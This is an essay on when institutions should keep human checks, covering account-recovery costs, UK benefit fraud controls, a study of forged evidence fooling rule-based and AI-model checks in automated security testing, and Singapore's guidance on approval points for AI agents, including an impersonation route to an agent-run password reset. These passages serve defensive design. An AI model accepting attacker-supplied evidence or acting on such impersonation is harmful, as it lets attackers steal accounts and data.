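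Replacing human officials with AI could look like progress at each step. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI officials could reduce petty corruption and make public services more efficient. Governments would also want to keep up with rival states and might prefer staff who never challenge their authority. Citizens could still vote, but elections would matter less if politicians relied on AI systems to write and interpret the laws.

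The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Oil wealth has helped some rulers ignore their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Many governments also pay pensions and disability benefits to people whose labour they do not need, which suggests that votes, laws and sympathy strongly influence how governments treat people.

The rest of the argument is a forecast, which assumes that AI will be able to replace most workers and officials, that governments will let it, and that citizens will fail to prevent the resulting loss of influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has kept advancing quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but no government has yet handed most of its administration or its army to AI agents, so nobody has seen how an established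 democracy would treat citizens whose work it no longer needed.

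## Deciding which checks to keep

One reason to keep people in a procedure is that they can refuse an order, but few institutions can afford to have someone examine every request. A check is worth keeping if the losses it prevents exceed its running cost plus the harm it does to honest people by delaying them or wrongly refusing or penalising them. The losses prevented include both the fraud the check blocks and the fraud it deters. To estimate them, a manager has to judge how many people would attack if the check were removed, but the records cover only those who attack now.

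This rule suits losses that can be measured in money. Nobody can put a sensible figure on the harm of stopping a political opponent's benefit as punishment, so checks that restrain an institution's own leaders need a separate justification.

### The cost of checking account recovery

Suppose a company receives 995,000 requests a year from honest customers who are locked out of their accounts, and *A* requests from hijackers. Each successful hijack costs the company $400. Having an employee check a request costs $6, and these checks stop 80% of the hijackers. The checks therefore prevent an average of $320 in losses per hijack attempt, but the company pays $6 for every request, including those from honest customers.

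| Hijack attempts a year | Losses prevented | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1.6 million | $6.0 million |
| 19,000 | $6.1 million | $6.1 million |
| 100,000 | $32.0 million | $6.6 million |

The check breaks even when 320*A* = 6 × (995,000 + *A*), or at about 19,000 attempts. Harm to honest customers raises that number. If the delay does $1 of harm to each of them, and staff wrongly refuse 1% of them at a cost of $50 each, the check does another $1.5 million of harm and breaks even at about 23,800 attempts.

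So far the example assumes that hijackers try equally often with and without the check. Suppose instead that the company sees 5,000 attempts a year with the check and would see 20,000 without it. At present 1,000 attempts succeed and cost $400,000. Without the check all 20,000 would succeed and cost $8 million. The check therefore prevents $7.6 million of losses, $1.6 million by blocking hijackers and $6 million by deterring them. Leaving aside the harm to honest customers, the company should keep the check if it expects more than 16,000 attempts a year after removal, even though it has only ever recorded 5,000.

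A rise of that size is plausible when attackers can repeat a trick with little effort. If most of the Instagram resets described earlier were thefts, attackers were stealing accounts at a rate of roughly 164,000 a year. Most companies are less attractive targets than Instagram, so this rate is a warning about how high the number can go rather than a forecast.

### A code first, and people for the rest

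The company can save most of the $6 million by sending a code to the email address or phone number already on the account. Suppose a code costs two cents and 95% of honest customers can receive it. An employee still checks the other 49,750, who have lost access to their old contact details. Hijackers can't read the code, so they claim to have lost access too.

With 5,000 hijack attempts, employees now handle 54,750 requests instead of a million. The whole procedure costs about $350,000 and still prevents $1.6 million of losses. It breaks even at about 1,000 attempts a year.

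The company could spend some of the saving on a more thorough check for the people who remain. At 5,000 attempts, a $30 check that stopped 95% of hijackers would cost another $1.3 million and prevent only another $300,000 of losses. It would be worth the extra money if there were more than about 33,000 attempts.

These figures hold only if hijackers have no access to the old email address or phone. Employees must also be at least as careful as before, because every serious attacker will now go to them. The hacker who called Clorox's help desk targeted the procedure for people who could not log in, which was weaker than the login itself.

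### Questions to ask about a step

Few institutions have figures like these for each of their procedures, but six questions can help them judge whether the missing figures are likely to be large.

- **Can the institution undo the action?** If it can do so cheaply, a later review may be enough. It can restore a deleted post, but it can rarely retrieve money that a thief has moved abroad.
- **Can someone who succeeds once do it again?** If so, attacks after removal may far outnumber those on record.
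- **Does the attacker control the evidence?** An employee who only rereads his documents will stop few good forgeries, however much time she has.
- **Can a penalty reach him?** If not, the threat of a later audit deters nobody, and the institution has to block the fraud beforehand.
- **Who bears the loss?** A manager whose institution passes its losses to others should count those losses too, because its own accounts will make the check look too expensive.
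- **Would anyone notice a failure?** When thefts look like successful transactions, the recorded losses are too low.

A benefits office could apply these questions to two changes that claimants often request. If a stranger changes the language of a claimant's letters, she will notice when the next one arrives, the office can change it back, and the stranger gains nothing. If he changes the bank account that receives her money, he collects the next payment, he can do the same to other claimants, and she may not find out until her rent is due. The language change needs no human check, but for the bank account change, the office could ask the claimant to confirm on a phone number it held before the request arrived.

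### Comparing the options

Keeping or removing a human check are not the only choices. The table compares seven measures, most of which work better in combination.

| Measure | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of every case | Rare, costly actions that are hard to undo | Most of the cost goes on honest cases, and reviewers tire |
| Human review of risky cases | Kinds of fraud the institution already knows | Attackers learn what looks safe |
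| Human review of a random sample | Finding new frauds and measuring how common they are | Blocks few false cases directly |
| Hard-coded check | Conditions that software can test exactly | Repeats any mistake in every case |
| Rate limit | Frauds that need many attempts | Attackers can spread attempts across many identities |
| Delay | Actions that the real owner would notice and stop | Honest people wait too |
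| Independent channel | Facts that somebody else knows | Fails if that source helps the attacker, and some honest people have none |

A delay does much less harm when it applies only to doubtful cases. If waiting a day does an honest customer the equivalent of $2 of harm, delaying all 995,000 recoveries does about $2 million of harm. Delaying only the 49,750 people who can't receive a code does about $100,000. During that day the company can send a warning to the old contact details, where the real owner of a targeted account can usually still read it. The employees miss 1,000 of the 5,000 hijackers, and if owners stop half of those 1,000, the delay saves $200,000.

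Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's benefits, reviews both risky cases and a random sample. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Since May 2022, a machine-learning model has flagged suspicious requests for a caseworker to decide. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains that caseworkers also receive some randomly chosen requests and cannot see the risk scores, so the scores can't sway them and DWP can compare the two groups. DWP found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

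The model also burdens honest claimants. It refers too many people aged 45 or over and foreign nationals relative to how often caseworkers confirm fraud in those groups. Of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, DWP had enough data to test only age. People the model refers have to find extra evidence, and the median delay is one day. According to the National Audit Office, the model had saved an estimated £4.4 million, a small amount compared with the £9.5 billion that DWP overpaid in 2024–25.

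Universal Credit also offers evidence for keeping independent channels. Employers report wages to the tax authority, and DWP uses those reports to calculate employees' payments. Self-employed claimants report their own earnings. *Welfare trends report* (2026), from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, concludes that the employers' reports have reduced overpayments linked to income. Among the self-employed, overpayments reached 32.5% of spending in 2020–21, far above the rate for other claimants. Part of that gap arose because DWP had suspended some checks on the self-employed that year, and their incomes are also harder to measure.

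DWP's forecasts for a fraud bill introduced in 2025 also support this. It estimated that requiring banks to help verify claimants' eligibility would bring a net benefit of £2 billion over ten years. It expected net costs of £124.5 million from stronger powers to recover money and punish offenders, and £21.8 million from powers to search premises. But groups that the National Audit Office consulted feared that the new powers would fall hardest on vulnerable claimants and people who had made honest mistakes.

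Sometimes the institution already holds the evidence a check needs. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that DWP had overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of income from other benefits. In some of these cases, DWP blamed the claimant for not declaring a benefit that its own records showed it was paying. A program could look up those records without adding work for claimants or staff.

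### Evidence that an attacker cannot write

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, September 2026) measured what happens when a check stops relying on evidence that an attacker can supply. The study examined a product that attacks computer systems to find weaknesses, then decides whether each attack worked, often by reading the system's reply. Anyone who can alter that reply can make the product report a weakness that doesn't exist and send engineers to investigate it.

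Fujiyama and Shamim tried to fool 15 of the product's rules for confirming a weakness and succeeded with nine, all of which relied on something the attacker could write. The other six relied on a secret the tester had generated, a signal that arrived by a separate route, or a second look at what the system had stored. They then predicted which of 16 further rules they could fool before attacking any of them. Thirteen predictions were correct with the tricks they had first planned to allow the attacker, and all 16 were correct when they allowed one more.

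Hard-coded rules were easier to fool than AI models when both checked the same reply. Three characters, such as "otp", were enough to fool some rules, while fooling four AI models typically took between 20 and 79. Adding the sentence "no password is returned to the client" caused two rules that searched for suspicious words to report exposed data in 88% of cases. The address comparison that failed at Instagram is a stronger kind of hard-coded check, because one of the two addresses comes from Meta's own records, which a thief cannot edit.

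When Fujiyama and Shamim added a panel of AI models to the rule as a second check, the system became slightly easier to fool. Attackers fooled the combination 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the rule alone and 6% for the panel alone. The combination accepted a finding if either part did, so an attacker needed to fool only the weaker one. Landau's arithmetic of independent checks applies only when a case has to pass all of them.

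The redesigned product confirmed a weakness only if a source outside the attacker's control supported it or at least two separate signals agreed. The attack success rate fell from 97% to 0% across 1,932 faked cases. An attacker who could forge two signals at once might still succeed, since the design accepts any two.

The redesigned product automatically confirmed only 18% of 39 genuine findings, compared with 100% before. Once it sent unclear cases to a human reviewer, it missed no genuine findings, but the reviewer had to examine the remaining 82% of them and 97% of the faked ones. No ordinary harmless cases reached the reviewer. Fujiyama and Shamim consider this the right way for such a system to fail, because attacks create most of the extra work. An attacker could still send so many fakes that the reviewer has no time to read them properly, so a human fallback needs a rate limit.

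The protection also disappears if the system under test is the attacker, because the tester has to send it the secret. An employer who confirms a false claimant's wages creates the same problem for a benefits office. Most of the study's evidence came from one application, and Shamim works for the company that develops the product. The 97% and 0% results are therefore weak evidence of how much fraud a bank or a benefits office would prevent. The way the rules failed is more likely to carry over to those institutions, because it depends on who supplied the evidence and not on what the evidence was about.

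### How to test a removal

An institution can first run the new procedure alongside the old one, which still makes all the decisions, and have staff study the cases where the two disagree. This is an easy way to find ordinary mistakes, but attackers still face the old check, so they have no reason to change what they do.

Dropping the old check for a small random share of cases can look safe in a trial, even if removing it entirely would lead to many more attacks. In the account-recovery example, a hijacker succeeds 20% of the time with the check in place. If the company drops the check for a random 5% of requests, his chance rises only to 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100% = 24%, so he has little reason to try more often. If the company removes the check entirely, his chance rises to 100%, which gives him much more reason to try.

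Simulated attacks fill part of this gap. The company can pay people to try to get past the new procedure, much as GAO did when it invented applicants for health insurance. The testers need time to fail and learn, because real attackers will have that time. They should also repeat any successful attack many times to see whether anything limits the damage.

After removing the check for most requests, the company should keep it for a random sample. Checking 1% of requests costs about $60,000 a year. If employees used to find four hijackers a month in that sample and now find 25, the company knows attacks have risen about sixfold, even if no customer has complained. DWP similarly reviews a random sample of existing Universal Credit claims to find out whether new types of error are appearing.

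The company should also decide in advance what would make it restore the check, since managers who have spent the saving will be reluctant to admit that removing the check was a mistake. In the example, removal stops being worthwhile at 16,000 hijacks a year, or about 300 a week. If only a quarter of victims report the theft, the company should restore the check at about 75 reports a week. It also needs to keep enough trained staff to do so quickly. Britain's experience with Universal Credit suggests this is difficult.

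### How Britain restored its checks on Universal Credit

In March 2020, when the pandemic brought a surge of claims, DWP relaxed its checks on claimants' identities, households and tenancies to pay people quickly. It also suspended the requirement that self-employed claimants show they ran a genuine business, and the assumption that they earned at least a minimum amount. The table shows the share of Universal Credit spending that DWP overpaid through fraud or error.

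| Year | Share overpaid | Changes to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 9.4% | Ordinary checks for almost the whole year |
| 2020–21 | 14.5% | Relaxed checks, with a review of pandemic claims from January 2021 |
| 2021–22 | 14.7% | Controls on the self-employed return from August 2021 |
| 2023–24 | 12.4% | DWP expands its reviews of existing claims |
| 2024–25 | 9.7% | These reviews reach full scale |
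| 2025–26 | 8.5% | Reviews continue |

Most of the rise came from people who joined during the first year of the pandemic. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), 25.8% of what DWP paid them in 2020–21 was overpayment, compared with 9.8% for people already on the benefit. Some of this reflected a rise in the self-employed share of claimants, from 5% to 13%. But unemployed, working and inactive newcomers all had overpayment rates more than twice those of existing claimants. The OBR concluded that the relaxed checks were probably the main cause, while hardship and a greater willingness to cheat may have contributed.

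In 2021, DWP went back over about 600,000 of the claims it had let through. It closed around 8% and corrected overpayments on another 4%. When it again asked self-employed claimants to show that they had a real business, many closed their claims instead of attending. This removed about 56,000 cases, or 11% of the self-employed group, largely without anyone examining the evidence. Some of those who left may have been honest people whose trade had recovered, or who could not face the paperwork.

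In 2022 DWP also began Targeted Case Review, in which staff re-examine existing claims. The claimant usually has two weeks to send evidence, and an agent then interviews them by telephone. DWP may suspend payments if the evidence doesn't arrive. The programme started with seven agents and took about three years to reach 6,000, about 2,600 of them employed by a contractor. Each agent completed about one review a day in 2024–25, while the clerk in the benefits office handles thirty cases a day.

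By March 2025 the programme had reviewed 1.15 million claims at a cost of about £358 million, or roughly £310 each. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives savings of £1,168 million if the department counts every prevented payment on the day it finds the error, and £581 million if it waits until the payment would have gone out. Each pound spent had saved £1.60 by March 2025 and should eventually save about £3.30. Both figures depend on an assumption about how long the overpayments would have continued. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimated from its forecast that the programme saved £0.7 billion in 2025–26 at a cost of £0.3 billion.

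That is a good return, but DWP had hoped for more. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) summarises a correction in which DWP's top official told Parliament that the department had initially expected £7 for every pound. The share of reviews that found a mistake also fell, from 32% in the first year to 24% and then 20%. Reviewers may have had to move on to less suspicious claims as the programme grew, or fewer mistakes may have remained. Either way, the average return is higher than the return DWP would get from hiring another thousand reviewers.

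The savings also don't account for the harm the reviews do to claimants. About four in five claimants reviewed in 2024–25 had a correct claim but still had to gather documents and sit through an interview. If that did each of them the equivalent of £50 of harm, the total for the 740,000 correct claims would be about £37 million, too little to change the conclusion. But a suspended payment can do far more than £50 of harm to a family with no savings.

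The evidence is less clear on how much the restored checks contributed to the fall in overpayments. DWP also increased its fraud and error staff from 4,700 in 2020–21 to 15,000 in 2025–26. Meanwhile, many of the pandemic claimants left, and others moved into groups with lower overpayment rates. The estimates also come from samples, and their margin of error is wide enough that the drop from 9.4% before the pandemic to 8.5% could be due to chance, although the rise and fall in between were too large for chance to explain.

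The National Audit Office thinks the Department for Work and Pensions should ultimately aim for a "cost-effective control environment", meaning it should add checks until another one would cost more than it saved. It also considers preventing overpayments the best value for money, because overpayments found later leave claimants with debts that the department has to try to collect.

### Where an AI agent should stop for approval

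The same choices arise when an institution gives an AI agent the power to act. Singapore launched guidance on such agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, revised in May and June.

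IMDA accepts that people cannot watch everything an agent does, and warns that constant requests for approval make them careless. It advises institutions to require approval at selected points instead:

- before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- before irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
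- when the agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database unrelated to its task;
- wherever the user has asked for it, such as for purchases above a chosen amount.

This is more specific than the EU's AI Act, which leaves open which actions should wait for a person. It also fits the decision rule fairly well. Payments and deletions are hard to undo, so a mistake does more harm. They are also usually a small part of an agent's work, so checking them takes less work.

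One of the framework's examples shows what can go wrong when an institution asks only about severity and reversibility. Dayos, a software company, built an agent to handle its employees' computer problems. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets and requests for access. It proposes a solution, the user confirms it, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. An engineer has to approve the agent's proposals for another 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

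Dayos classed password resets as low in severity and fully reversible. That is true when the agent resets the wrong password by accident, but not when a stranger poses as an employee, because he can copy confidential files before anyone changes the password back. He will also confirm that the reset solved his problem. The attack on Clorox began with a few such resets. Dayos may verify its employees' identities in ways the example doesn't mention. But its three questions do not include whether an attacker controls the evidence, and an institution that copied them could automate the step that attackers want. Elsewhere IMDA does recommend studying how an attacker might compromise the system and tracing where untrusted data can travel through it. An institution should do that before it sorts actions into levels, because the answers can change an action's level.

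For risky actions, IMDA prefers controls built into the surrounding system to instructions that the agent might ignore. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of personnel sets which employees' records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Separate hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees a bank account number. A person still makes the important decision, but only once a month, before the agent has read anything that could contain a stranger's instructions. The cap limits how much an attacker could steal in a month but would not stop a false expense claim small enough to fit under it.

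The framework also suggests ways to check whether reviewers are paying attention. An institution can record how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. As with the coding agent discussed earlier, a low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, so the institution should also test reviewers with planted harmful requests.

IMDA advises blocking an action by default if a reviewer can't be reached. This is clearly right for a supplier's payment that can wait until Monday, but a customer locked out of her account on a Friday evening would go the whole weekend without access. The institution therefore has to include the cost of night and weekend reviewers before it decides that it can afford a human check.
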